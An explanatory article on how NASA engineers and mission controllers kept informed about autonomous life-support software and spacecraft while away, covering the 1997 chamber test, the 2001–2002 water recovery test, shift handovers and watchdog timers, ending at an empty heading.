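# Keeping absent human supervisors informed about autonomous life-support and habitat systems

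## What the engineers supervised and why their absence mattered

Regenerative life support equipment turns the carbon dioxide and waste water produced by people in a sealed cabin back into oxygen and drinking water. In the 1990s NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston began running such equipment on the ground for months at a time under software control. The engineers responsible for it spent most of their working hours on other things, checked on it a few times a day, and came to the laboratory when something broke that the software could not fix. This arrangement saves a great deal of labour, but people who are not watching need a way to find out that something has happened, work out what they missed, and take over.

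The engineers were away on purpose. In earlier tests, they had staffed a console for two eight-hour shifts a day, watching readings and adjusting settings by hand (Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, 2002, *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*). In 1997, four people lived in a closed chamber for 91 days while software managed the flow of oxygen and carbon dioxide between the crew, a chamber of growing wheat and a waste incinerator. The software needed six to eight hours of console time in a typical week, plus a few hours for each harvest and each burn.

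Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998) point out in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* that a shuttle flight had dozens of people monitoring its systems around the clock. The Mars base timeline used in the paper gave each crew member one hour a day to monitor, inspect, calibrate and repair everything. A radio signal can take 40 minutes to travel to Mars and back, so the crew could not get quick help from Earth.

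### The water system

The Johnson water recovery system ran under software control for more than a year in 2001 and 2002. It cleaned volunteers' urine and water from showers and hand washing in four stages. First, in the biological water processor, microbes growing in a packed bed and on the inner walls of long coiled tubes broke down organic compounds and ammonia. In the reverse osmosis stage, a pump then forced the water at high pressure through membranes that held back salts and other inorganic compounds. About 85 percent of the water came through nearly clean, and the rest stayed behind as brine. The air evaporation system soaked the brine into a wick, blew hot air across it and condensed the vapour, leaving the salts on the wick. Finally, the post-processing system brought the water to drinking standard, using beds of ion exchange resin to remove inorganic traces and ultraviolet lamps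 to remove organic ones.

*Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery, 2003) lists the targets for each stage. Total carbon starts at 600 milligrams per litre and should fall to 20 after the microbes, to 3 after reverse osmosis and evaporation, and below 0.5 at the end. Such an elaborate plant is attractive because it saves weight. The system then planned for the International Space Station needed about 3,000 pounds of filters and other supplies a year, and the engineers projected 250 pounds for this one.

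Much of the hardware is slow. A valve turns in three or four seconds and the evaporation heaters warm the air in five minutes, but a reverse osmosis cycle lasts about four and a half hours, and engineers who changed a setting often waited days or weeks to see whether it had helped. A person at a console has little to do for most of that time. But a loss of circulation is still urgent, because the microbes cannot go more than five or six hours without feed water flowing around them.

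### What the software did and what it left to people

The center's control software, 3T (for three tiers), has three layers that run at the same time but at different speeds. *Situation Awareness of Onboard System Autonomy* (Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and Hudson, 2005) gives the figures for life support. The bottom layer, the skill manager, works on a scale of 1 second, driving individual pumps and valves and reading the sensors. The middle layer, the sequencer, works on a scale of 30 seconds and combines those actions into procedures. The top layer, the planner, takes a few minutes and schedules procedures to manage resources such as drinking water and oxygen. In the water test, the engineers did most of the planner's job themselves. The layers pass commands down and results back up.

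Turning a valve shows how the lower two layers divide the work. The sequencer first checks whether the valve is already in the wanted position. If not, it activates the skill that turns the valve, waits for the valve's sensor lines to confirm the new position, and deactivates the skill. If confirmation doesn't arrive within a set time, the attempt counts as a failure, and the sequencer looks for another method in its library of procedures. When it runs out of methods, it safes the hardware, which means putting it in a protected state where it can stay until help arrives.

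The software handles many small faults alone, so the ones that reach the on-call engineer tend to be difficult. By then, the software may already have tried its remedies and changed the hardware's settings.

The engineers still had plenty of work to do. Sensors drift, so the engineers had to calibrate them by hand, and even deciding when to do so was hard to automate. A wick in the evaporation system needed replacing about every 45 days. The engineers also had to tune the control strategies as they learned how the plant behaved, which meant suspending the automatic strategy and typing in revised actions. They dealt with unplanned faults too, including computer failures, poor network performance, data acquisition problems and microbes clogging their tubes. Schreckenghost and colleagues found that biological equipment was more likely to behave unexpectedly than physical and chemical equipment.

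Dorais and colleagues argue against trying to program a machine for every situation, using a Mars rover as their example. Much of the development time and onboard computing would go to situations the machine will probably never meet. A machine that can call a person for help is simpler to build. The argument seems right for a water plant too, but it counts only the designer's effort and leaves out the difficulty that shifts to the person who gets the call.

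### Supervising without watching

This kind of work is called supervisory control. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) define it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run automatically. The computer closes the control loop, measuring and correcting by itself, while the person sets its goals and occasionally adjusts it. Their examples include nuclear power plants and modern aircraft, where the supervisor normally sits in front of the displays. The definition does not require this, and the Johnson engineers stopped sitting at the displays.

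Instead, they used intermittent monitoring, checking the running system at intervals. Bonasso and colleagues report that during the water test the engineer on duty checked every six hours, including on weekends. The 2002 account roughly agrees, giving three to four checks a day. (Schreckenghost and colleagues wrote in 2005 of checks every three to four hours, perhaps a slip for three to four a day.) If faults occur at random times and nothing else draws attention to them, an engineer who checks every six hours will find them after three hours on average and after six at worst, which is about as long as the microbes can last.

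The same pattern would hold for astronauts. *Supporting group interaction among humans and autonomous agents* (Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues, 2002) describes a crew that spends its days on science and other manual tasks while "on call" for the life support system. When something unusual happens, crew members must quickly form an overall view of the system without having followed the data, and they need help with the work they have just dropped.

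An engineer who does step in seldom wants to take over everything. Adjustable autonomy, as Dorais and colleagues define it, is the ability of an automated system to move among many levels of autonomy while it operates. A person may change the level, and so may another system or the software itself. "Level" covers several things:

- how complex the commands are that the system carries out
- how many of its subsystems it controls
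- in what circumstances it overrides a person
- how long it runs by itself

At Johnson, an engineer could suspend a single procedure or the automatic control of a whole subsystem, for instance to calibrate a sensor, while fault detection continued. Schreckenghost (1999) explains in *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy* that the monitoring software ran separately from the software that issued commands, so a person working in manual mode still got cautions and warnings.

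Each such change is a handover in which responsibility passes between software and a person, and an understanding of the current situation should pass with it. Handovers also happen between people, as when one engineer's week on duty ends and another's begins. A changed setting or a new name on the roster transfers responsibility at once, but passing on an understanding of the situation takes longer.

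### Being alerted and being informed

Human-factors researchers call that picture situation awareness. Schreckenghost and colleagues use Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of the situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status in the near future. At a water plant, an engineer might read that the level in a tank has dropped, recognise that the stage upstream has stopped supplying it, and foresee when the tank will run dry and what will stop as a result.

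People pick up much of this by watching a system all day. If they look in only every six hours, they have to piece it together each time, and may slowly get worse at doing so. According to the 2002 account, engineers who are less involved from day to day could lose their skill at responding to anomalies through lack of practice. Bonasso and colleagues expect them to forget how to work the displays and to be less sure what normal readings look like. These predictions are plausible and come from people who ran such systems, but neither paper reports measurements to support them.

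So an absent supervisor may not learn that something has happened, and one who does may no longer know the state of the system.

Suppose the feed pump of the reverse osmosis stage stops at eleven at night, just after the evening check, when the engineer is at home. Bonasso and colleagues describe what follows when that stage goes down. The evaporation system keeps supplying the post-processing system from its tank of condensed water until the tank empties. Post-processing then goes into standby, and so does the evaporation system, which is no longer receiving brine. Upstream, water that the reverse osmosis pump would have drawn off begins to collect. To hold the level steady, the software slows the biological processor's feed pump until that pump stops too, leaving four stages idle.

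An engineer who relied only on the six-hour check might not learn until five in the morning that the reverse osmosis feed pump had stopped at eleven the night before. With a pager that worked perfectly, the engineer would know by a minute after eleven.

Suppose the alerted engineer takes a few hours to get to a computer, and the schematic on the screen shows four idle stages, ultraviolet lamps off and a second pump at zero speed. Most of those readings would be normal for a healthy plant in standby. The engineer can't tell whether the first pump broke or the software shut it down because the pressure on the membranes had risen too high. The pressure has since fallen, so the current reading doesn't settle the question. It is also unclear whether the second pump is broken or slowed down as designed, and whether water is still circulating around the microbes or, if not, when it stopped. The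 engineer needs to know about the circulation to decide whether to drive in at once or wait until morning. The page that alerted the engineer contained none of this information. It supplied one element of the first of Endsley's levels and very little of the other two.

The engineer needs an account of the hours between the alert and the moment they look, and somebody or something has to collect it during those hours. A more detailed page could have helped explain the cause, if the software had recorded it, but it could not have covered later events, which had not happened yet at a minute past eleven. Schreckenghost and colleagues wrote in 2002 that, since nobody was monitoring most of the time, the software had to store the transient information that a person would later need, including what each control action was meant to do and what it did. By 2005 they were building summaries of events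 that were no longer evident from the state of the system.

The researchers at Johnson treated the two problems as separate jobs from early on. Schreckenghost's 1999 list of a supervisor's tasks has separate headings for monitoring in real time, reviewing past operations, and intervening. *Situation views* (Thronesbery and Schreckenghost, 2003) describes software that gathers the data on a group of related events so that a supervisor who already knows about an anomaly can start investigating it.

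Engineers also need alerts, because even a complete record of the night can't help an engineer who has no reason to open it before five in the morning. During the water test, the engineers could read logs and displays from their offices but had little notification software, so they kept interrupting their other work to check. The Distributed Collaboration and Interaction (DCI) system, which NASA developed from 2002 on, came to include one service for notifying people of events and another for summarizing them.

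## On-call specialists and shift handovers at NASA in the 1990s

Before NASA had software to keep people informed, they updated one another by talking. During a flight, Space Shuttle mission controllers worked in shifts around the clock at the same Houston center that housed the life support laboratories. At the end of a shift, each controller handed over an ongoing situation to a replacement, and off-duty specialists had to be ready to help if something broke.

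Emily Patterson and David Woods of Ohio State University observed 16 shift changes during STS-76, a 1996 flight to the Russian space station Mir, and described them in *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control* (2001). Nuclear plants and other process industries were also looking for ways to keep fewer people on duty when nothing was wrong. A plant run that way depends on people who arrive in the middle of a problem, and somebody has to brief them quickly.

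Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, later compared the Shuttle observations with others from nuclear plants, a railway dispatch center and an ambulance dispatch center. They report that the Shuttle fieldwork consisted of 67 hours with five controllers. Most of the detail below comes from their paper.

### What happened at a shift change

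The two shifts overlapped by an hour, but the controllers spent only a small part of it briefing each other. Before the conversation, the outgoing controller wrote a one-paragraph summary of the shift in the log by hand. The incoming controller read recent log entries and the flight plan, glanced at the displays, and listened to the voice loops, the audio channels on which controllers talk and overhear one another. The two then sat down together for an update, which Patterson and colleagues say typically lasted ten minutes. *Uniting Computers, People at Mission Control* (1998), an Ohio State University press release about the same research, reports that incoming controllers asked questions for about five minutes.

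The questions were often as general as "What's going on?" Woods said in the release that much of the talk was about what people were doing and about events nobody could yet explain. A display could show the new controller the current cabin pressure, but not that the pressure had been fluctuating oddly.

Every Shuttle update the researchers observed also included the outgoing team's view on possible changes to the plan. In one case, an auxiliary power unit, which drives the Shuttle's hydraulics, had a leak. The outgoing controller thought the crew should turn it off during reentry to avoid relying on a faulty unit. The unit's readings would not have shown this opinion or the reason for it. Because the update included both, the incoming controller could defend a recommendation if someone reopened the question in the next eight hours.

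Incoming controllers also challenged what they heard. Of the 75 questions the researchers counted, only eight were attempts to catch an error, such as "Do you know that for sure?" The others opened a topic, asked for more detail or confirmed that the listener had understood. The count doesn't show how often a challenge exposed a mistake. But Patterson and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with a fresh view were better at noticing that a team had settled on the wrong explanation, so a handover can improve a team's understanding of a problem as well as degrade it.

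The conversation between the two controllers was one of several checks. The incoming mechanical systems controller also took updates from three supporting staff and then briefed the incoming Flight Director, who leads the whole team. The outgoing shift could hear these exchanges and correct any errors. The outgoing controller then stayed beside the replacement for the rest of the hour. Responsibility passed the moment the new controller began answering the audio system. Once, the outgoing controller kept responsibility for several extra hours when a problem in an auxiliary power unit was still undiagnosed.

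No incoming controller repeated the information back to confirm it, and no pair covered the topics in a fixed order, though both are familiar safeguards. The paper did not measure how well any of the practices worked, so it doesn't show whether those omissions mattered.

The Shuttle research also identified seven problems that can occur when an update fails. Four are failures of situation awareness, as defined earlier. The new controller may have a wrong model of the system's state, not know of important events, be unprepared for the effects of earlier events, or fail to anticipate later ones. The other three concern the work itself. The controller may lack knowledge needed for a task, drop or repeat work in progress, or change goals and plans without good reason. Problems with the work can occur even when the controller knows the system's exact state, as when an engineer undoes a colleague's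 half-finished repair.

### How on-call specialists kept up

Mission control had two people on call each day, each covering 12 hours. They had to take a 15-minute update daily, even if nothing had happened. Off-duty controllers also checked on their own subsystems from time to time, well before their next shift.

*How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands* (Woods and Patterson, 2000) uses a hydraulic leak to explain why those updates were worthwhile even though most would never be needed. A few minutes after a Shuttle launch, a mechanical systems controller noticed an unexpected drop in the hydraulic fluid of an auxiliary power unit. The first decision was whether to abort. A quick calculation put the leak rate below the preset abort limit, so the Shuttle continued into orbit.

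The controllers then had to brief the Flight Director and the rest of the team while planning what to do before the ascent ended. They decided to have the crew shut down the power units in a different order to help them diagnose the leak. After that, controllers of other affected subsystems and the engineers who had designed the unit came with questions. Meetings followed about the docking with Mir and the return to Earth, and the team called in more people.

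Each step gave the controllers more to work out and more people to inform. Woods and Patterson call this escalation, and because of it, the people who could best brief a newcomer are busiest when the newcomer arrives. A specialist who already knows the mission needs to hear only what has changed. Patterson and Woods (2001) also stress prior knowledge, and found that controllers who missed updates could be left unprepared.

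The life support engineers had a harder version of this problem. On-call shuttle specialists could ask someone who had been at a console for hours, but nobody had been watching the water plant. An engineer who opened the display at five in the morning could read a log, as an incoming flight controller did, but could not then discuss it with someone who had been on watch.

Patterson and colleagues recommended using automated logs to supplement a handover briefing by a person. They did not think the automated logs available in 2004 could replace one. Mission control already had software that detected and recorded changes in sensor data, and controllers were expected to review its output before a handover if there was a known problem. But those logs did not show which changes were significant or unexpected, which plans were unusual, or what was urgent.

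### Software that explained itself at the wrong time

NASA had been trying for some years to give controllers software that would help them deal with faults. In *Making intelligent systems team players*, Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues (1991) evaluated the agency's intelligent fault management systems, programs that detect and diagnose faults as they occur, to learn how to design the way people and such programs interact. Jane Malin of Johnson Space Center led the work. Her co-authors included Woods and Debra Schreckenghost, who later worked on the life support software.

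The report documented a pattern of operators ignoring the software when under pressure. Woods and Patterson cite the report and explain why this happened. An expert system would complete its own diagnosis, then present it with an explanation. By then the controller was comparing possible causes, planning repairs, and trying to separate the effects of the fault from the effects of the attempts to fix it. The program did not adjust the timing or length of its message to fit this work. Its explanation was also separate from the displays the controller was using, so relating the two was extra work that required looking away from the system. Controllers stopped paying attention to the program and continued working on the problem.

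Woods was an author of both works, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The mechanism is still plausible, and it had a precedent in the nuclear industry, which tried to automate fault diagnosis with simpler techniques in the early 1980s. Those systems added to the flood of data operators faced after a fault, and the industry abandoned the attempt.

Woods and Patterson object to explanations given only once, after the fact, because people solving a problem together tend to give their reasons as they go. That objection fits a controller who is in the room, but an engineer who has been away for six hours can only get an explanation afterwards, and is not in the middle of reasoning that it could interrupt. The engineer still has the other problems they describe. Long messages that hide what matters and explanations that don't connect with the readings waste time when there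 may be little to spare. If the software doesn't record its reasons as it acts, they may be impossible to recover later.

In *Design for Interaction Between Humans and Intelligent Systems During Real-Time Fault Management*, Malin, Schreckenghost and Thronesbery (1992) proposed treating the user as one of the subsystems in a larger system of people and programs. Designers should first work out which activities and information the parties need in order to coordinate, and treat the screens and controls as a separate matter. On this view, a neat display can still be useless if the underlying software doesn't export the reasons for its actions. The life support group encountered this problem, and Schreckenghost and colleagues had to modify the control software itself to report its actions and its assessment of the situation.

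### The 91-day test of 1997

The group's first life support software did less. It was used in a 1995 test in which a man spent 15 days in an airlock connected to a chamber of wheat, which absorbed his carbon dioxide and supplied him with oxygen. According to Bonasso and colleagues, the software monitored the crop's climate and nutrients and issued cautions and warnings.

Two years later, in the 91-day test, software took over the transfer of gases. The wheat could supply oxygen for only one of the four crew members, and physical and chemical equipment supplied the other three. The software ran continuously from 6 October to 19 December 1997, or 74 days by the count in *Human-Agent Teams for Extended Control Operations in Space*, by Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues.

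The staffing figures are the main evidence that supervisors could afford to be elsewhere:

| Work at the console | Time |
|---|---|
| Typical week | 6 to 8 hours |
| Each waste incineration | 6 hours more |
| Each planting and harvest | 3 hours more |

Accounts disagree about the staffing this replaced. Schreckenghost and colleagues report two eight-hour shifts a day for earlier tests, and another account reports three. With one person per shift, that is 112 or 168 hours a week. Comparing the old and new staffing can't isolate the effect of the software, because the tests and equipment also differed, but the gap in hours is too wide for those differences to explain all of it.

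The weekly figure slightly overstates the software's benefit. During parts of the test, the crew's solid waste was burned every four days, and at that rate incineration would add about ten and a half hours a week. Planting and harvesting, every 16 to 24 days, would add about one more hour a week. A busy week therefore took roughly 18 to 20 hours, still less than a fifth of the lower estimate for the old arrangement.

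Much of the remaining work was routine. Engineers calibrated sensors and copied data logs to a central computer by hand three times a week, because the machines had no common interface. Before each burn they started the incinerator's control software and reconnected its data.

Even calibrating a sensor required coordination between the engineer and the software. Calibration makes an oxygen sensor report high readings. If the software acted on those readings, it would start removing oxygen from the plant chamber and could lower the level too far. The engineer therefore had to take the sensor offline first, and anyone who checked the system during the calibration needed to know that the sensor was offline.

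Engineers checked the system about as often as they later checked the water plant, but only from the test control room, because the test rules prohibited monitoring and control from anywhere else. The developers knew remote access would be useful, but they thought running a test from offices was too big a change for people to accept at once, so they set out to prove the software reliable first.

The software looked for conditions that needed a person and sounded an alarm in the control room when it found one. An engineer elsewhere would learn of the alarm only if a colleague heard it and told them. The test therefore cut the hours engineers spent at the console but gave the software no way to contact them when they were away.

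### Displays for someone who had not been watching

In 1998, Schreckenghost and her colleague Carroll Thronesbery drew on the test to propose displays for supervisors who checked the system only occasionally. The displays would compare planned activities with those the software had carried out, link each action to its intended effect, and keep a history of each anomaly.

For about a day before each waste burn, the software stored the wheat's oxygen for the incinerator instead of sending it to the crew. An engineer who saw only that the flow to the crew had stopped might suspect a failed valve. With the plan on the same display, the engineer could see that a burn was due the next day and that the stoppage was part of the preparation. If the display still showed the burn as not done after its scheduled time, the engineer would have reason to investigate.

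Supervisors also want to know why the software took an action and whether it worked. A list of commands shows that the software opened a valve, but not that it did so to raise the carbon dioxide around the wheat, or whether the level rose. During the test, the engineers discovered a flow controller installed with its signals reversed, so that a 1 meant no flow and a 0 meant flow. Reinstalling it would have been expensive, so they wrote a procedure that allowed for the reversal. Anyone reading the raw signals without knowing this would have mistaken flow for no flow, and vice versa.

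Names caused a similar but smaller problem. The software might use "v0102" for what an engineer would call "the blower valve". Schreckenghost and colleagues argued in 2002 that the interface should translate these names, since the control software does not need the translation. The interface could also label a combination of valve and pump settings as an operating mode that an engineer would recognise, and warn of side effects, such as a fan making the cabin noticeably louder.

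An anomaly history records the diagnosis and the software's response, something like an outgoing controller's log entry, and includes events that no longer show in the current readings. In a Shuttle handover, these displays would supply much of what an incoming controller read before sitting down to talk, and the plan would even cover some of the conversation that followed. But the displays had no obvious equivalent for an outgoing controller's doubts or for the argument about whether to change the plan, and they could not answer an engineer who asked, "Do you know that for sure?"

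Schreckenghost and colleagues also came to think that supervisors should hear about ordinary performance, because people who know how a system normally behaves are better prepared when something goes wrong. The Shuttle's daily updates for on-call staff are based on the same idea. However, every routine report takes up some of the time that the automation was meant to free.

### Deep Space 1 and the four tones

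NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory also worked on keeping absent supervisors informed, but at a much greater distance. Its Deep Space 1 probe, launched in October 1998 to test new technologies, carried an experiment called beacon monitoring. Spacecraft operators normally receive a full stream of engineering data at scheduled times and check it for trouble, which ties up large antennas and staff. In the experiment, software on the probe assessed the probe's condition and chose one of four radio tones to send.

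The first tone meant that all was well and nobody needed to collect data. The second meant that something interesting but not urgent had happened, and operators should make contact when convenient. The third meant that operators should make contact within a certain time, because the spacecraft's condition might get worse or important data might be lost. The fourth meant an emergency that the spacecraft could not handle alone. A tone is much easier to detect than a data stream, so a smaller antenna could receive it.

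The tone did not indicate the cause, so the software also prepared a summary of engineering data for the operators to collect once they made contact. The summary included more detailed readings from around the time of an anomaly. The project tested both the tones and the summaries in flight in 1999.

Because one of the four tones meant that the probe was healthy, operators had reason to investigate if they heard nothing at the expected time. If the probe had sent a signal only when it needed help, they could not have told a healthy spacecraft from one whose transmitter had failed or whose antenna pointed the wrong way. The alarm in the 1997 control room had this problem, because it was silent both when the gas system was healthy and when the alarm was broken.

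## Unattended water recovery and the faults that struck between checks, 2000 to 2002

In the 1997 test, engineers never had to leave the control software unattended, because other life support equipment still needed people on site around the clock. The water recovery system had no such equipment, so the water team had to decide whether to trust the software to run the plant while everyone was asleep.

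The test was meant to produce drinking-quality water for at least six months, according to *Integrated Water Recovery System Test* (Campbell, Finger and colleagues, 2003). The team started the biological processor and the reverse osmosis stage in April 2000 and added air evaporation and post-processing that December. They began testing all four stages together in January 2001, and the software ran them until 15 April 2002.

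### A failing power supply

The control engineers set a goal of running the plant unattended 95 percent of the time, mainly to get the water team thinking about autonomous operation. This allowed about 36 hours of attendance a month, but the team needed far more during the first phase.

In the spring of 2000, a power supply began to fail in the rack of computers that ran the biological processor. The failing supply made the computers reset, and each reset reduced the pump speeds to zero. Feed water then stopped circulating around the microbes, which could survive only five or six hours without it. When a reset came after the last check of the day, at about 11 pm, the laboratory staff arrived in the morning to find the colonies dead.

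Bonasso and colleagues report that the team lost two weeks to the first failure while it grew new colonies. Starting a biological processor from nothing takes longer: about 30 days for the Johnson plant and 71 days for a successor that NASA started in 2013, according to Meyer, Pensinger and colleagues (2016) in *Results of the Alternative Water Processor Test*. They call the 71-day delay unacceptable for a long mission and one of the main reasons for hesitation about relying on microbes to treat a crew's water. A fault that went unnoticed for one night could therefore disrupt water treatment for weeks.

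Nobody could tell why the computers had reset, and once someone restarted the software, it ran normally for days before the next reset. The team put people back on watch around the clock. After a weekend of more frequent resets, it took both stages off automatic control and ran the pumps and valves by hand, reasoning that a pump or membrane was much less likely to fail than the computers. This was sensible, because automation that fails more often than the equipment it protects makes the plant less safe.

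After the control engineers replaced the power supply, the water team kept its night shifts for about two more weeks. It went back to automatic control only when the software caught a real hardware failure, a broken pump in the biological processor. The resets had been intermittent, so a few days without one were weak evidence that the problem was gone. Catching the broken pump was better evidence because it showed the software doing the night shift's job.

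The water team's manager was still cautious when all four stages started in January 2001. For the first two weeks, the control engineers could monitor the plant remotely during the working week, but someone from the test team had to be present overnight and at weekends. At the end of the month, the manager allowed the plant to run unattended.

### The duty roster

From February 2001, the control engineers took week-long turns looking after the plant remotely. The engineer on duty, called the Prime, was scheduled to check it every six hours, every day of the week. The Prime could open the laboratory's displays on a home computer and receive live data over a NASA dial-up connection. If a computer lacked the display software, the Prime could open a web page with a table of logged data, which had a new row every five minutes.

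The displays showed each stage as a diagram with its tank levels and pump speeds, and the Prime could click on a part for more detail or plot its past readings. They also linked to operating notes by the lead control engineer, which the others used to judge whether the software was working properly. If a display lost its data connection, it gave an audible and visible alarm, but this helped only if someone had the display open.

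Security rules prevented the Prime from sending commands from home, so restarting a stage meant going to the laboratory, even when the remedy was simple. Team members told one another about manual work by phone and email.

Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues describe a slightly different routine in *Distributed Operations among Human-Agent Teams for Testing Crew Water Recovery Systems*. During the day, the Prime kept the displays open while in the office and tried to check every four hours when out. Overnight, the Prime was on call in case someone noticed a problem, but the laboratory was empty and no software sent alerts, so it is hard to see who would have noticed one. The only safeguards at night seem to have been the 11 pm check and the arrival of the laboratory staff at four or five in the morning.

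### How long a fault could wait

If someone checks the system every T hours and a fault is equally likely to start at any moment, the next check comes on average T/2 hours after the fault starts, and at most T hours after.

Discovery doesn't restart a pump, though. If the microbes survive S hours without feed water and the Prime needs R hours to reach the laboratory and restore it, the colony dies whenever the wait is longer than S − R. For a fault that stops the feed water, the chance of this is:

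(T − (S − R)) / T

The formula applies when S − R is between zero and T. If S − R is longer than T, every fault is found in time. The table uses the lower survival figure, five hours, and assumes one hour for travel and repair.

| Evenly spaced checks per day | Average wait | Worst wait | Faults that kill the colony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 50% |
| 4 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 33% |
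| 6 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 0% |

If the microbes last six hours instead of five, the colony still dies in one case out of six with four checks a day. Six evenly spaced checks a day would save it every time, but one engineer would have to do them day and night for a week.

Checking more often during the day helps less than the average wait suggests. If an engineer checks every four hours from 7 am to 11 pm, the average wait is 2 hours 40 minutes. But a third of faults will start during the eight hours of the night, and on the same assumptions half of those will kill the microbes. The laboratory staff arrived early, which shortened the overnight gap and made their check one of the more useful of the day.

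The survival limit also became less strict as the test went on, because the staff learned to revive the microbes even after a power cut that lasted from just after the 11 pm check until the staff returned. Bonasso and colleagues say that an overnight power failure then posed little problem. The membranes and resin beds downstream could not recover in that way.

### Pumps that kept their last settings

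About every six weeks, corrupted data packets on the network caused the sequencer, the middle layer of the control software, to stop working. Unread messages from other programs then piled up in the server that passed messages between programs. After about an hour, the server crashed and brought down every program connected to it, including the ones that logged data and the skill managers, the bottom layer that drove the pumps and valves.

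When the skill managers crashed, the electronics kept sending the pumps and valves their last commands, so pumps that needed to stop kept running. Two of these crashes damaged the plant. The resets of 2000 had instead shut off pumps that were needed.

In one fault, the air evaporation system was pumping condensed water to the post-processing system. With no software to turn it off, the pump emptied the tank and began pushing air into the ion exchange beds. The team had to shut down the post-processing system and repack the beds by hand.

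The other crash came while the software was adjusting the water level in the gas-liquid separator, a vessel between the biological processor and the reverse osmosis stage. To do this, it had slowed the pump that fed the biological processor. The reverse osmosis stage kept drawing water at its usual rate, so the separator ran dry. The stage then pulled air into its membranes at high pressure, which ruined them. Both pump settings were correct when the software set them, and did harm only because they stayed in place too long.

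A remote check could easily have missed the start of such a failure. At first, the displays received data only from the skill managers, which kept running for about an hour after the sequencer stopped. A Prime who checked during that hour would presumably have seen live, normal readings and gone to bed.

Bonasso and colleagues write that the sequencer "inevitably" failed in the six hours after the last check. One failure every six weeks makes eight or nine in a year. If failures were equally likely at any hour, the chance of eight in a row falling in that quarter of the day would be about one in 65,000. Something that happened on the network at night may have caused them. Or the engineers may have mainly remembered the failures that did damage, since by day someone in the laboratory could have restarted the sequencer before the server crashed. Which explanation is right affects how long faults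 can be expected to go unnoticed, because faults that tend to start soon after a check wait nearly T hours for the next one, not T/2.

### The watchdog timer and the state log

The engineers added a watchdog timer to each skill manager so that the system would respond to the fault even if nobody noticed it. If more than five minutes passed without contact from the sequencer, the skill manager put its own part of the plant into a safe state. The air evaporation system turned off its heaters and condensate pump. The biological processor switched to running separately from the other stages, with its inlet and outlet pumps off.

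The engineers installed the five-minute timers soon after restarting the test in March 2001. The timers let the skill managers act long before the message server crashed and took them down. Bonasso and colleagues say that network failures did no more damage for the rest of the test. When a Prime found the plant stopped six hours later, the test had lost some water production but no membranes.

The timers also allowed the skill manager for the biological processor to send a message to the displays when it lost contact with the sequencer. The Prime could see how long contact had been lost, and an error log recorded the times so that the Prime could look up what had happened just before. But the message went only to the displays, so it could not wake anyone.

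Another limit was that the timers ran on the same computers as the skill managers, so they could respond when the sequencer failed but not when their own rack lost power. The failure of 2000 would probably have killed the microbes even with the timers in place.

The building lost power five or six times during the test. Each time, all the pumps stopped and the valves stayed where they were. Hardware failures halted the plant about 25 more times. Before the plant could resume after a stoppage, someone had to work out what every stage had been doing. The engineers therefore wrote a separate restart procedure that saved the state of the whole plant every 30 seconds.

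If the reverse osmosis stage stopped 20 minutes into its brine-concentrating phase, the sequencer read this from the saved file on restart, moved any valve that was out of position, checked that the right pumps were on, set the phase timer to 20 minutes and continued. This worked because the procedures already checked a valve or pump before commanding it and skipped any step no longer needed. The staff could restart the plant faster and with fewer mistakes because they no longer had to reconstruct its state by hand.

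### What the 98.75 percent figure measures

Bonasso and colleagues report that the software ran unattended for 6,684 of the 6,768 hours in the test period, or 98.75 percent. They also give an average downtime of about six hours a month, but the remaining 84 hours, spread over 282 days, come to about nine. The six-hour figure would be right if the 84 hours were spread over 14 months, roughly the time from February 2001 to April 2002, so Bonasso and colleagues may have mixed up two periods.

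The meaning of the result depends on which period the 6,768 hours (282 days) cover. The resin beds lasted much longer than expected, so the team cut them to a third of their size and restarted the test in March 2001. The last planned configuration finished on 25 December, and 282 days before that is 18 March, which fits the restart well. If that is the right period, it excludes the microbe deaths of 2000 and begins at about the time the engineers installed the watchdog timers. However, Schreckenghost and colleagues apply the same percentage to the year from spring 2001 to spring 2002.

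The 84 hours probably don't include every stoppage either. If they did, the roughly 25 hardware halts and five or six power cuts would average less than three hours each, which seems short when some of the repairs involved new membranes or repacked beds. The figure more likely covers only the hours when the control software itself was down.

An absent supervisor also can't tell from total downtime how long each outage lasted. Recalibrating a sensor took part of the software down for a few seconds at a time, and the plant could tolerate many of these interruptions. But fourteen six-hour outages would add up to the same 84 hours, and each one could kill the microbes.

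### Events that the log missed

The Prime's web page and the engineers' records both relied on logs that had gaps. The skill managers sent out data every 15 seconds, but the log kept only one reading every five minutes, to limit how much data people had to analyse. The software cleared particles from the reverse osmosis membranes by running water backwards through part of the stage. This process, which the engineers called a slough, took no more than four minutes, so it could start and finish between logged readings.

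When readings are taken every five minutes, a four-minute event has at best an 80 percent chance of coinciding with one, and a two-minute event has a 40 percent chance. The sign of a slough was the recirculation pump running in reverse at a third of its normal speed, and the log often did not show it.

The engineer in charge of the stage needed an accurate count of the membrane cleanings, or sloughs. At first, the software cleaned the membranes every eight cycles, or about every 36 hours, but the water got worse towards the end of that period. The team experimented for more than a week and a half before settling on every four cycles. It had to repeat the experiments as often as once a month, because new membranes and test configurations changed the best interval. Without a reliable record, the engineer had to search through days of the sequencer's detailed logs to count the sloughs.

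The control engineers solved this by adding a detector to the display software. It checked the 15-second data for a reversed pump and, when it found that the pump had reversed, put a "yes" in the next row of the five-minute log. This gave a four-minute slough about 16 chances to register instead of at most one, without making the log longer. The detector could record only events that the engineers had already identified as important and knew how to recognize in the data.

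Over the year, pressure sensors, flow meters, a blower and the main reverse osmosis pump gradually wore out, often with symptoms that came and went. Some devices began taking a few seconds longer to start, and the software treated the delay as a failure. At first, neither the water team nor the control engineers could tell whether such problems came from the hardware or the software. They added logging to investigate each one, and needed about six months to learn how each stage normally behaved. Plotting old readings helped, but Bonasso and colleagues found it a slow way to detect problems, especially when the change was almost invisible from one day to the next.

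### Emailed notices and the web trial

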